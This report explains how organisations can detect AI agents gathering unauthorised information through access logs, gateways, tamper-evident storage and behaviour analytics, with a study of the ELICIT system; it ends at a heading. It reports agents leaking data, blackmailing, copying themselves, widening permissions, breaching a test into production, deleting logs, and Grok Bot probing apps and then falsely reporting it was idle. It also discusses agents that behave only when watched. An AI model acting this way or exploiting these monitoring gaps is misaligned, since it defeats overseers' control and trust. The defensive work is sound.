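# Detecting reconnaissance through logs of an AI agent's information access

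## How an embedded AI learns about its surroundings, and why that might be visible

In computer security, reconnaissance means gathering information about people, systems or safeguards to prepare for an action the organisation has not authorised. Security teams have long looked for it in computer records of who opened which files and who searched for what. Companies and governments now also give AI models access to their files, and a model placed in an unfamiliar organisation has to look up a good deal before it can do useful work. Defenders who log those lookups may be able to notice a model collecting information for something other than its assigned task. How well they can do this is an open question, and much of the tested evidence comes from studies of human employees.

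Here, an agent is an AI model that carries out a task by calling tools such as file readers, search engines and databases. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes the typical agent as a language model connected to external tools, data sources, memory and a planning procedure. Such an agent works without continuous human intervention, so nobody is watching as it reads.

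### One office task and the record it leaves

Suppose a facilities manager asks an agent to draft the renewal letter for the office cleaning contract. The agent searches the shared drive for the contract and gets back six file names. It opens the current contract, then a price list. The letter has to go to whoever can approve spending of that size, so the agent next opens the purchasing policy and looks that person up in the staff directory. It then returns a draft to the manager.

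The whole run, from request to draft, is one session. A tool call is a single request to a tool, together with its arguments and result, and this session had five. The access log records those calls, including the search words, the files opened, and what came back. It leaves out the reasoning that many models write before they act, which is a different kind of evidence.

The agent knew from training what a renewal letter looks like and that contracts tend to have notice periods. The manager's request supplied the particular contract. The agent had to look up the current price, the sum above which a director must sign, and the director's name. Facts like these, which are specific to one organisation and not supplied by general training, are local knowledge. Some local knowledge comes with the task, and the agent must look for the rest. Only this search appears in the access log as a series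 of choices.

These sources are harder to separate than the example suggests. Agents with tools may still draw on what they absorbed in training, as the Australian Signals Directorate notes, and their output often does not show which source they used. Someone reading the finished letter could not tell whether the notice period came from the contract or from the model's general idea of contracts. Training can also give a model knowledge of its surroundings. According to *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), developers reportedly used data from the US Department of War in fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen material. A model fine-tuned on an organisation's documents has less to look up, and an agent with a memory may have looked things up weeks earlier, in another session.

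### The argument for watching reads

The idea of catching an attacker at the preparatory stage is an old one. Lockheed Martin adapted the military notion of a "kill chain" to computer security in 2011, and the version that Microsoft describes has eight phases, of which reconnaissance is the first. Defenders who recognise an early phase have a chance to stop the later ones. Carried over to an agent inside an organisation, the reasoning goes like this:

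1. A harmful plan needs local knowledge.
2. An agent that lacks this knowledge has to read or search to get it.
3. The organisation's systems record what the agent reads and searches for.
4. Defenders can notice the unusual reads before the agent carries out the plan.

An agent working towards a fraudulent payment, for instance, would need to know who approves invoices and up to what amount. Those facts are in particular documents, and opening them creates a log entry.

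The first step is probably the safest, though some damage takes very little knowledge. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that installs software patches and has broad write access. An employee outside the privileged IT group tells it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes them. It needed no reconnaissance because the request already contained what it had to know.

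The inference that an agent will search for the knowledge it needs is weaker, because the agent may come across that knowledge while doing something else. The agent in the office example opened the purchasing policy to address a letter properly, and the approval limits were in the same document. It is also doubtful that the log has no gaps. Tools can act outside the boundary that an organisation monitors, and FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access* cites a US counterintelligence bulletin in which 44% of surveyed organisations had minimal or no visibility into agent activity.

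A suspicious read will be noticed only if it looks unusual and somebody checks the log in time. Often it won't look unusual, because an honest agent and a fraudulent one could leave the same log entry when they read the purchasing policy. To separate malicious activity from activity that is legitimate but odd, an analyst has to consider the user's role, the current task, the data and the wider organisation. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) gives this as the reason both hand-written rules and learned models still produce far more false alarms than analysts can review. Checking in time is also difficult because agents can work faster than people can monitor them.

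A single read can serve as a warning only if all of these premises hold. But a plan that needs a dozen local facts may take a dozen reads, and noticing one of them could be enough. How much this helps defenders depends on where the facts are. If all twelve are in a folder that the agent has to open for its task anyway, defenders have almost no chance of noticing the reconnaissance.

### Why insiders are the usual comparison

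The standard definition of an insider, in *Defining Insider Threats* from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), covers any person with authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources. The threat is that the insider will use either that access or an "understanding of an organization" to harm it. Local knowledge is therefore part of this definition, alongside passwords and badges. In *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, published in 2025 by the British defence think tank RUSI, Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer use a similar definition and observe that it works for AI once "entity" replaces "person".

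The comparison fits because an agent, like an employee, is already past the outer defences. It logs in with valid credentials and opens files it has permission to open. Because the access itself is not evidence of wrongdoing, a defender has to ask what it was for.

An agent's reconnaissance may be easier to observe than an employee's, because the agent has more to learn. Microsoft acknowledges that the kill chain has a reputation for working poorly against insiders, and DTEX Systems (2020), a security vendor, offers a plausible reason: a human insider already knows the email formats, roles and responsibilities, and may even be the person who holds the data. Employees learn much of this over years of ordinary work, which no log records as reconnaissance. An agent starting its first session in a new organisation has an insider's access but none of this knowledge, so it has to acquire it within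 hours, through tools. This is the best reason to expect access logs to work better on agents than on people, but it weakens as more organisations fine-tune their models on internal documents or let agents keep long memories.

Pistillo and his co-authors make the most direct case for treating AI as an insider. Three of the four work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and they published their memo in June 2026 for a US government audience. They argue that models now have authorised access to classified networks, sensitive data and cleared staff, and with it a "special understanding" of the institutions they serve. They add that models can act against those institutions' wishes. In research settings, models have leaked information, attempted blackmail, sabotaged work, tried to copy themselves elsewhere and covertly extended their own permissions. Pistillo and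 his colleagues therefore conclude that the insider risk from AI is "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind. Yet most US insider-risk rules still refer to "a person", so existing programmes may not cover AI.

The argument behind the phrase supports only the claim that a leak does similar harm whether an employee or an AI agent sends the file. It does not establish that an agent preparing a leak would leave the same traces as an employee, or that methods that catch employees would catch agents. The memo recommends adversarial testing of models in the settings where they will work, robust and continuous monitoring that reports and blocks misaligned actions, and control measures that prevent harm even when a model gets past the testing and monitoring. It does not specify which records the monitoring should draw on or how well it would perform.

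The paper also cautions that misbehaviour in controlled adversarial tests does not necessarily show that models will behave that way in deployment, although it considers the results reason enough to prepare. Two later incidents are relevant to this caveat. In June, according to Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026), an agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government Medicare statistics portal, including non-public files. In July, agents broke out of a controlled test with reduced safeguards and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because the July case began as a test and did real damage outside it, testing and deployment are less separate than the caveat implies. Neither case shows how often an agent on an ordinary office task looks for things it should not.

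The same article covers a Trellix survey of 600 security chiefs. Of these, 78% already count AI agents and machine identities as insider risks, and 95% work at companies that linked an AI system to an insider incident in the past year. The 95% includes incidents of any severity, and Trellix sells security products, so the figure is better evidence of how the industry classifies agents than of how dangerous they are. Official guidance has changed more slowly. CISA revised its insider-threat guide in September 2026, but SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) notes that the guide's new AI material covers people using AI to deceive employees and leaves out agents as insiders.

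Another argument for monitoring is that tests before deployment cannot catch every threat. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines an "agentic insider threat" as an agent whose goals went subtly wrong in training and which passes every evaluation. No evaluation could detect such an agent, but only because passing them all is part of the definition. The definition also requires the agent to behave correctly under monitored conditions, so an agent that met it would leave no suspicious entries in its log whenever it detected the logging.

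### How an agent differs from a human insider

Programmes for detecting human insider threats rely partly on signs that an AI agent does not give. According to CISA, many malicious insiders act on a grievance, such as a missed promotion or a dismissal, and a manager may notice the resentment before anyone notices suspicious file access. An agent has no such personnel record. Martin and Mercer acknowledge that security practitioners struggle to find valid early signs even in people, and they think it is harder still with AI. Detection therefore depends more on the record of what the agent did.

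An agent's access log is long because an agent can read far more than a person. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) contrasts agents with traditional insiders, whose threat depends on motivation and limited attention. A clerk who opens four hundred files in an afternoon stands out, but an agent asked to summarise a project archive may do so every day, so volume alone is weak evidence of its purpose.

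An agent's session usually starts with a written request, so a reviewer can compare what the agent read with what it was asked to do. This is harder with an employee, who has a job title, standing duties and a stream of spoken requests, and it may be impossible to reconstruct why she opened a given file months earlier. For an agent working on the cleaning contract, opening the purchasing policy makes sense, but opening the security team's rota does not. The comparison is less useful when requests are vague, and the Australian Signals Directorate counts the ability to pursue underspecified objectives among the things that set agents apart from earlier systems.

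One model can run in hundreds of sessions at once, and some agents start sub-agents for parts of a task. Defenders can therefore compare the behavior of many near-identical agents, which they could never do with human insiders. But a fault that came from training is present in every copy, so comparing them may show nothing unusual. Copies can also share a memory or a set of files, in which case one session's log may show the information being read and another's may show the action that used it.

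Defenders can also rerun an agent's session, which they can't do with a human employee. They can restore the files, repeat the request and check whether the agent opens the same folders. Identical prompts may still lead to different actions, because of randomness in the model or small changes in its context and environment, so defenders would need enough reruns to estimate how often the agent takes a given action. Agents may also act differently during evaluations, so a rerun that looks like a test may not reproduce the original behaviour.

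### Four numbers for judging an alarm

Any rule that flags some sessions and not others will miss some reconnaissance and raise some false alarms. The counts below, invented for illustration, cover 10,000 sessions. The agent carried out reconnaissance in 50 of them.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reconnaissance | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Innocent | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 239 | 9,761 | 10,000 |

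The detection rate is the share of true cases that raise an alarm, which in this table is 40 out of 50, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that raise an alarm, 199 out of 9,950, or 2%. Precision is the share of alarms that are true cases, 40 out of 239, or about 17%. The base rate is the share of all cases examined that are true, 50 out of 10,000, or 0.5%.

Roughly five in six of these alarms are false, even though the rule wrongly flags only one innocent session in fifty. It flags about 199 of the 9,950 innocent sessions (2%) and 40 of the 50 guilty ones (80%). In a laboratory test with equal numbers of innocent and guilty sessions, the same rule would have a precision of about 98%. Precision thus depends heavily on the base rate, and the caveat in the Apollo Research memo applies especially to the base rate. An adversarial test can show that a model is capable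 of reconnaissance, but it cannot show how many sessions in ten thousand would contain any, because its designers chose the conditions.

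## Recording what the agent reads

Only recorded reads can trigger an alarm. If an agent opens the security team's rota through a route that nobody logs, its session raises no alarm, and defenders who later measure the alarm's accuracy will count that session as benign.

### One record, field by field

In the office example, the agent's fourth tool call opened the purchasing policy. A useful record of that read could look like this (the values are invented):

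| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 October 2026, 10:42:17.306 UTC |
| Session | S-20418, call 4 |
| Started by | Typed request from a person |
| Assigned task | Draft the renewal letter for the office cleaning contract |
| Responsible person | Facilities manager, staff number 0731 |
| Agent | Office assistant, version 3.2 |
| Model | example-model-2026-09-01 |
| Account used | office-agent-service |
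| Parent session | None |
| Tool | read_file |
| Arguments | /finance/policies/purchasing-policy.docx, all pages |
| Item returned | Document D-1182, version 7 |
| Amount returned | 14 pages, 61,440 bytes |
| Access | Allowed |

The session number links this read to the other four calls, and the time shows their order. A reviewer can use the assigned task to judge whether the read had a purpose, and can ask the responsible person about it. The versions matter because a model update can change what an agent reads, and an edit to the policy changes what the agent could have learned. The log should also include refused requests, since they still show what the agent was looking for.

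The amount of data returned is easy to overlook, but Ben Naim (2026), in *What to Log for AI Agent Activity*, calls the byte count the field that matters in a record of data access. If an agent consults a sensitive table and later copies all of it, the two log entries differ in little besides the byte count. Ben Naim works for ARMO, a company that sells cloud security software, and his specification is one of the more detailed in print.

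Existing products supply many of these fields. Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions* describes the log of an agent that investigates faults in cloud systems. Each tool call produces one event when it starts and another when it ends, and both have the same call number. The events contain the tool's name, its arguments, its result and the name of the sub-agent that called it. The fields common to all events identify the agent and the conversation but not the person responsible, so a reviewer has to identify that person from another source.

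People disagree about how much of a tool call's arguments to keep. To protect privacy, Ben Naim would record that an agent called a file reader with a path of a certain type and sensitivity, but leave out the path itself. He argues that defenders could still notice an agent reading from a secrets folder for the first time, which is true only because his separate record of data access keeps the resource's address. Search words aren't kept in any other record, so searches for "cleaning contract" and "who can approve payments without a second signature" might both appear as one short piece of text. This is a serious loss for detecting reconnaissance, because the search words are often the clearest evidence of what the agent was looking for.

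### Four places to make the record

| Place | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own software | Task, model version, tool calls, hand-offs to sub-agents | Whatever the software fails to report |
| A gateway in front of the tools | Each call that passes through it, with arguments, results and refusals | Calls that take another route |
| The operating system | Programs started, local files opened, network connections | The task, and often the content of requests to remote services |
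| The data store | Access to its data by any route | The task, often the session, and reads of copies held elsewhere |

The agent's own software is the only one of the four that has the whole context, including the request and the model's replies, but it is also the least reliable. As Ben Naim points out, a compromised agent can stop reporting or report falsely, and the tools developers use to trace an agent's steps depend on the same voluntary reporting.

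A gateway is a separate program through which the agent must send its requests. It checks each request against a policy, passes it to the tool and returns the answer, so it can record these exchanges without the agent's cooperation. Many gateways work with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. For example, SecurityInfoWatch's *Netskope Expands Security Controls for AI Agents Using Model Context Protocol* describes a product that logs MCP sessions and each tool's requests and responses. But a gateway can't record requests that bypass it, and an agent that holds its own login token for the email system can read email directly.

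Sensors in the operating system monitor what programs do, so they are well suited to detecting an agent that runs commands on its own machine. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists detectors for commands that search for passwords or private keys and for tools that map the local system. Google's monitor can take up to a minute to start, and a short session like the cleaning-contract one might be over by then. It also keeps no data unless its analysis finds an incident. This is good for privacy, but an investigator who becomes suspicious a month later has no record of earlier reads to check.

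A data store's logs record a read however the agent made it. Google runs a second set of detectors over the audit logs of its databases and its permission system, and one of them fires when an agent's account looks up its own roles and permissions. The finding is low severity if the account was allowed to make the request and high severity if it was not. But such logs contain little about why the agent made a request. Ben Naim gives the example of a cloud log that records an agent's service account calling a model at 14:32:07, but not the prompt behind the call or its connection to seventeen other calls in the session.

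These gaps are a reason to record reads in at least two places, with a common identifier so that defenders can compare the records. If a read appears in the data store's log but not in the gateway's, the agent has an unmonitored route, which is worth knowing even if the read was harmless.

### The NewCore case

In November 2026 NewCore, which sells identity and gateway software for agents, published a case in which two of these records disagreed completely. It had given employees Grok Bot, an office assistant from xAI, and connected the assistant to their work applications through NewCore's own gateway. According to *xAI's Grok Bot Reached for Corporate Data Unprompted, Then Said It Hadn't* (2026), over five days two bots made 31 requests that nobody had asked for. The gateway held each request, notified the owner's phone and let the request expire after three minutes without approval. None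 of the requests reached any data.

Buzzarena's *Ils demandent à Grok de ne plus agir sans autorisation* gives the times of the bots' access attempts. The first employee had asked his bot about his calendar, and it tried to open the calendar again at 18:50 and 19:40 that evening and three times the next day. NewCore then set up a second bot to see whether this would happen again. Its owner gave it some real work and refused four offers of recurring check-ins, and the bot replied that it would stop offering. The owner ended the last conversation at 16:14. At 7:46 the next morning the bot tried to access Google Calendar, a minute later Gmail and the code-hosting site GitHub, and then the note-taking service Notion. From 11:13 it tried the applications again. When the owner asked that afternoon what it had been doing, the bot checked its history and answered that it had been idle, although the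 gateway had logged twelve requests that morning.

xAI's support team told NewCore that the requests came from a built-in feature, a background check-in in which the bot looks for work it could offer to do. The company's servers start these check-ins, so a closed laptop makes no difference, and they do not appear in the chat history. That is probably also why the bot denied them. Social Mag's *Grok Bot poursuit ses vérifications malgré les refus répétés d'un salarié* reports NewCore's own view that the model could not find the background turns in the history it consulted, which explains the false answer without any intention to deceive. On 12 November xAI added a setting that lets administrators switch the check-ins off. They remain on by default.

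NewCore sells the product that caught the requests, so it has an interest in the story. Its detailed evidence covers only two accounts, and Social Mag notes that nobody outside the company has publicly verified the logs, so the count of 31 relies on NewCore's own claim. The mechanism is better supported, because xAI's public list of changes now includes the new setting.

Nothing in the case suggests reconnaissance as defined here. The vendor had designed its assistant to look for useful work. But all 31 requests were attempts to read, according to Playtech.ro's *Grok, inteligența artificială a lui Elon Musk, a încercat să acceseze e-mailuri*, although the connected applications also allowed writing. An analyst might also expect reconnaissance to sweep through every connected application, as the assistant did. The example record has a "Started by" line because of this case. A background turn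 has no assigned task, so a reviewer who finds the task field empty needs to know whether a person, a schedule or the vendor's server started the agent.

### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

An agent with write access to its own access log could erase the evidence of its reads, just as the Australian Signals Directorate's patching agent deleted firewall logs. It might do so out of malice, because of an injected instruction, or in a misguided attempt to free disk space. To prevent this, a separate system should write the log somewhere the agent's account cannot change or delete it. The account should not be able to read the log either, since the entries show where sensitive material is and which reads defenders can see.

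Defenders can also use an append-only store or a tamper-evident log. An append-only store accepts new entries but prevents changes to old ones. A tamper-evident log makes changes detectable, usually with hashes. A hash is a short string computed from data, and it changes if the data change. Each entry includes the hash of the one before it, so altering entry 200 breaks its link to entry 201. To hide the change, an attacker would have to recompute every later hash, and defenders could still detect it if they had kept a copy of the latest hash elsewhere. Ben Naim considers append-only storage enough for analysts and for software that learns normal behaviour, but asks for tamper evidence where an auditor will rely on the log.

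Neither protection helps if no system recorded the call. Numbering the calls in each session exposes some of these gaps, because if call 6 follows call 4 in the log, an entry is missing. Numbering can't reveal a session in which no calls were logged, which would have been the case for the Grok Bot check-ins without a gateway.

The log store also needs monitoring. In Microsoft's system, the agent's actions go into one store, while a separate activity log records operations on the agent, its identity and that store. Someone who deleted the first log would leave an entry in the second. When an agent runs on a vendor's servers, the customer may be unable to read the logs. Grok Bot's platform gave customers no record of individual background turns, so neither the agent nor the customer could reach any records xAI kept.

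### Whose read was it?

A log entry is of little use if nobody can tell which agent made the request and on whose behalf. Suppose forty agents reach the shared drive through the example's single account, office-agent-service. The drive's log shows that this account opened the purchasing policy, the security rota and the payroll calendar within a minute. That could be one agent collecting information about the organisation or three agents doing ordinary jobs. Zohar Alon, NewCore's chief executive, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that most existing identity products assume human users and rely on fixed service accounts that were never meant for agents. Alon has a commercial interest in this claim because he sells an alternative, but the example of the forty agents shows that the problem is real.

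Having the agent act under an employee's identity is worse in one respect, because the data store records the agent's reads as the employee's. She may then face questions about files she never opened. Her own record of normal behaviour also becomes unreliable, because it mixes her habits with the agent's.

When one agent starts another, the log may not show that their sessions are connected. If the agent working on the cleaning contract starts a sub-agent to find out how approvals work, the sub-agent's session, seen alone, is a direct search for information about the organisation's safeguards. With a reference to the parent session, a reviewer can see that the agent needed to know whom to address a letter to. Conversely, reads that look harmless separately may amount to reconnaissance together, as when five sub-agents each make one unremarkable read and the parent combines the answers. Microsoft's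 log has fields for linking this activity. All events that follow from a single request share one identifier, another identifies the step that caused the current one, and hand-offs between agents have their own event type.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has fields for an agent's identifier, name and version. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* points out that these help a developer trace a fault, but that the standard has no field for what an auditor needs to know, which is who authorised the agent to act and under what limits. Organisations can fill the gap by issuing a separate, short-lived credential for each session that names the agent, the task and the person responsible, and by requiring every sub-agent to present a credential derived from that one. NewCore says its gateway already limits credentials to a single task. Attribution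 failures also affected ELICIT, a system for detecting human insiders.

### What a complete log leaves out

A log can have an entry for every tool call and still be a poor guide to what the agent knows, so a vendor's promise of a complete log may be true only in a narrow sense.

The entry for the purchasing policy shows that the agent received all fourteen pages, but not whether it used the name of the approving department on page 2 or the approval limits on page 9. Tools that return one page or section at a time narrow the possibilities, as long as the log keeps the page numbers. Even then, a page may contain several facts, and the log cannot show which ones the agent used.

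An access log has no entries for what the agent knows from training or what it infers. An agent that reads twenty purchase orders for a spending summary might notice that every order above £10,000 has two signatures. It has then learned the approval limit without opening the policy, and all twenty reads were part of its task.

Search results are a less obvious gap in the log. Many search tools return an extract from each matching document, so an agent may read a sentence from a confidential memo without requesting or opening the memo. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* has a field for the documents that a search returned, in which each entry should have at least an identifier and a relevance score. A log with only this minimum shows that the memo was among the results, but not the sentence that the agent read. Defenders can record that sentence by storing the extracts. Storing the document's version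 may also allow someone to reconstruct the extracts later, if the search software has not changed.

An agent can use notes to carry knowledge from one session to the next. It might learn on Monday how invoices move through the finance department and save a summary in a notes file. When another session opens the notes on Thursday, its log shows one short read. To understand that read, a reviewer needs an entry for the writing of the notes, an entry for each later reading, and a link from the notes back to the session that produced them. Some systems insert stored memories into the model's prompt before the agent makes its first tool call, so Thursday's log of tool calls would not show them. A copy of everything the model received at the start would. OpenTelemetry also has fields for that text, but its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* makes recording it optional.

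Checking whether a log could be used to reconstruct a past incident is more useful than asking whether it is complete. Ben Naim suggests picking an incident from the last ninety days and using the log to determine what input triggered the agent, which tools it called and in what order, what data it read and how much, whether a given output left the system, and whose permissions it used. Each question that defenders cannot answer from the log points to a missing field. They can also run a test agent that reads a hundred known files and count the resulting log entries.

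### Standards and legal duties

OpenTelemetry is the closest thing to a common format, and it is still changing. Its conventions for agents had the status "Development" in spring 2026, and the project has since moved its definitions for generative AI into a separate repository. Greptime (2026), a blog post from a database company, lists changes to these conventions in five successive releases, including new rules for MCP and document searches. One release replaced the field that named the AI provider. The project also says existing logging software should not switch to a newer version by default, so two products in the same company may describe the same read in different terms. Somebody has to translate between them before sessions can be compared.

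MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, includes logging as a defence. The version reproduced in Prompt Risk DB advises organisations that deploy agents to log each agent's identity, its data access and tool use, and the intermediate steps of its actions and decisions. It adds that logging may discourage attackers who want to stay unnoticed. It does not specify which fields to record or where to record them.

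Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime, and other articles require providers and users to keep the logs they control for at least six months. These requirements do not apply yet, because an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, to 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

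Many office agents will fall outside Article 12 even then. An agent that ranks job applicants would count as high-risk, but one that drafts letters about cleaning contracts normally would not. The article also specifies little about what a log must contain. It requires logs to record events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system's operation, and lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. A company could plausibly comply without keeping the search words or document versions needed to detect reconnaissance.

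### Storage and privacy

The size of a log depends mostly on whether it includes the results of each call. Suppose an organisation runs 10,000 sessions a day with 50 tool calls each, and each call produces 2 kilobytes of descriptive fields and an average result of 60 kilobytes. Over ninety days, the fields alone take up 90 gigabytes, while the fields and results together take up about 2.8 terabytes. Searching the log can be harder than storing it. According to Greptime, OpenTelemetry stopped recording every message as a separate event because long conversations produced many small events that were painful to query and connect.

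Investigators sometimes learn of an incident only months afterwards, so there is reason to keep records for a long time. Ben Naim recommends keeping records of tool calls and data access in quickly searchable storage for at least ninety days, then in cheaper storage for as long as the applicable rules require. He gives that period as one year under the payment-card industry's standard and six years under the US health-privacy law. Software that learns normal behaviour needs at least thirty days of records.

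Long retention makes the privacy problem worse. An agent that handles an employee's mail produces a log of her correspondence, and Social Mag observes that mail and calendars also contain information about colleagues and outsiders. If the log keeps her requests word for word, it also records her working day. OpenTelemetry warns that search words, tool arguments and results may contain sensitive information. A log with full results is a second copy of everything the agents have read, so a thief would find much of the organisation's local knowledge in one place.

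Ben Naim proposes removing prompts and outputs before they reach the log and keeping only their size, a sensitivity label and a hash. If a leaked document turns up, investigators can compute its hash and show that a particular session produced it. He claims that in most investigations this is stronger evidence than the full text. He may be right about leaks of exact copies, but changing a single word changes the hash, and reconnaissance often leaves no leaked document to compare. Hashes work better for the files an agent reads, because the organisation still has the originals and can look up what, for example, version 7 of the purchasing policy contained.

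A reasonable compromise is to keep document identifiers, versions and amounts for a long time, and search words and search extracts for a shorter time, encrypted and open only to a reviewer with a recorded reason to look. Employees should know that the log exists and what it contains, especially where an agent acts under their names.

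## Comparing an agent with its own past and its peers

Ten thousand sessions a day, with 50 tool calls each, add half a million entries to an access log, more than any analyst can read. User-behaviour analytics software reduces these to a short list by learning each user's normal activity and flagging departures from it. Vendors developed it to monitor employees, and the most detailed evidence from a working office is still about people.

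### From log entries to a ranked list

The software first turns log entries into numerical measures, such as documents opened in a session, folders opened for the first time, or searches per hour. It uses past activity to estimate a baseline, a statistical description of what is normal for each measure. It also compares each user with a peer group of similar users or sessions.

Suppose the office assistant drafts another renewal letter, and this time it opens 14 documents. The counts below are invented.

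| Comparison | Past sessions | Sessions with 14 or more documents | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| This agent, renewal letters | 200 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Other copies of the agent, renewal letters | 4,000 | 120 | 3% |
| All copies, all tasks | 50,000 | 9,000 | 18% |

A rule that flags anything seen in fewer than 1.5% of comparable sessions would raise an alert if it compared today's session with the agent's own past, but not if it used the sessions of the agent's peers. Perhaps some of those peers work for departments whose contracts have long annexes, and today's contract is the first of that kind to reach this agent. 14 documents is not unusual across all the assistant's work, which includes summarising archives.

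Software often fits a probability curve to the past counts so it can estimate how rare a value is, even one that has never occurred. The estimates are least reliable at the far end of the curve, where alerts come from, because there are few past sessions to check them against.

One unusual count proves little, so the software combines several weak alerts into a score, for example with Bayes' rule. Suppose that 1 session in 200 contains reconnaissance (odds of 1 to 199), and that the alert for an unusual count fires in 40% of reconnaissance sessions and 2% of innocent ones. That alert multiplies the odds by 20 and raises the probability of reconnaissance to about 9%. A second alert fires when a session opens a folder that no earlier session on this task has opened. If that happens in 30% of reconnaissance sessions and 3% of innocent ones, the second alert multiplies the odds by another 10,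 and the probability reaches about 50%.

Multiplying like this is valid only if the two alerts are independent among innocent sessions and also among the rest. One broad search that returns many files from a new folder would set off both alerts, and the true probability could then be much closer to 9% than to 50%.

Finally, the software ranks the cases by score, and analysts work down the list. Some systems also confirm a case only when different kinds of evidence support it. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (Kausar, Muallem and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated organisation with eight malicious insiders. Confirmed false positives fell from 33.7 per run to 0.2, but the system took longer to confirm each case.

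### ELICIT, tested on a working network

*ELICIT* (Maloof and Stephens, 2007) describes a system that combined all these steps on a real corporate network to find insiders who violate need-to-know, the rule that access is proper only when the assigned work requires it. Its opening example is Leandro Aragoncillo, an intelligence analyst whom the FBI arrested after he allegedly ran extensive searches about the Philippines, which lay outside his assignments, and printed or downloaded 101 classified documents.

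Sensors on the company's internal network captured 284 days of traffic, which software converted into more than 91 million events by more than 3,900 users. Each event recorded an action, such as listing a folder, reading a file, searching or printing, with details such as the time and the file name. Reads made up 42% of events and searches 1%. The researchers also collected job titles, departments, projects and office floors to compare people who did similar work.

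ELICIT had 76 detectors. One fired when a search contained any of thirteen sensitive terms, such as "proprietary". Another fired when someone printed on a different floor, which was rare, since 32,475 of 34,279 documents went to a printer on the user's own floor. A third used the user's history to estimate how likely the amount of browsing in their busiest 15 minutes was. A fourth detected documents taken from the public folders of people outside the user's department, projects and email contacts. Three experts on insider cases helped set the thresholds, and for print jobs they chose a probability of 1.5%. The detectors were based on hypotheses about how insiders behave, and MITRE, the research organisation where Stephens worked, later examined such hypotheses in controlled experiments.

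A Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by conditional probabilities, combined the alerts. The top variable was whether the user was a malicious insider. Below it were 76 activities, and below those were the 76 detectors. The experts estimated how likely malicious and innocent users were to engage in each activity. The researchers settled for a simple tree because more complicated designs would have needed more probabilities than the experts could reasonably supply. The tree treats the activities as independent once it is known whether the user is malicious, so it can overcount related alerts, as described above.

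The traffic contained no known insiders, so a red team (colleagues who play the attacker) simulated some. Its members adapted real espionage cases, used their own accounts and chose their own methods. An intermediary removed their events from the traffic and later put back one run at a time, telling the researchers the month but not the user. Six runs produced usable results.

| What the insider gathered | Days active | Days flagged | Rank among all users |
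|---|---:|---:|---|
| Technical documents on aviation | 4 | 4 | 1st every day |
| Financial records, first person | 1 | 1 | 1st |
| Financial records, second person | 3 | 2 | 341st, then 1st twice |
| Varied proprietary documents, before leaving the company | 4 | 4 | 1st three times, then 2nd |
| Documents on knowledge management | 5 | 5 | 1st or 2nd on four days, then 20th |
| Aviation software from an internal repository | 2 | 0 | 149th, then 238th |

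With a threshold score of .5, ELICIT flagged the insider on 16 of 19 active days, a detection rate of 84%. On an average working day it scored 1,548 users and flagged 23 innocent ones, a false-positive rate of 1.5%, so even when it caught the insider, nearly everyone it flagged was innocent. The 19 days also came from only three people, which makes the sample smaller than it appears.

Maloof and Stephens also report an area under the ROC curve of .92. An ROC curve shows how the detection rate and the false-positive rate rise together as the threshold falls. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. Random guessing would give .5 and a perfect detector would give 1. The area is convenient for comparing detectors, but it averages over every threshold, including those that would flag hundreds of people a day.

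### Where ELICIT failed

ELICIT was built around documents and had no detector covering the software repository server, so it missed that run even though the sensors recorded the downloads. The missed day in the financial run had a similar cause. No detector was specific to the financial system, and the insider's 135 events that day set off only two alerts. On the next two days, when the insider's activity increased and became more varied, 22 and then 20 detectors fired. An incorrect proxy setting sent the traffic from two other runs around the sensors. The researchers excluded both runs, so the 84% detection rate applies only to activity that the sensors could record.

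Before the analysis could begin, the researchers had to link events to users. Initially, 83% of events had no user attached, often because they came from file shares or websites that did not require a login. The researchers inferred the user from other events on the same machine at around the same time, and their inferences matched two network engineers' judgement on 99 of 100 sampled events. This left 28.6% of all events without a user, mostly from 25 machines running automated processes. That loss was tolerable in a study of employees, but a study of agents would need those events because the automated processes would be its subject.

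Administrative staff were 10% of users but accounted for 39% of false alarms, a per-person rate nearly six times that of everyone else. Their jobs involve reading a lot of material from many departments, and ELICIT treated both volume and breadth as suspicious. An agent that works as a general office assistant has a similar job, so it will probably cause more false alarms than one that only processes invoices.

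Every detected insider run also ranked high in the number of daily events, at around the 75th percentile. Maloof and Stephens checked whether ELICIT was merely flagging heavy users and found almost no correlation between the number of events and scores. But they calculated this correlation only among users who had scored above .5, and it can be weak within that group even if high activity helped users get into it.

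The red team had instructions not to mix benign and malicious activity during a run, so that the intermediary could separate the two cleanly. The study therefore did not test whether ELICIT could find reconnaissance mixed into an ordinary day's work.

### What a high score on the CERT data means

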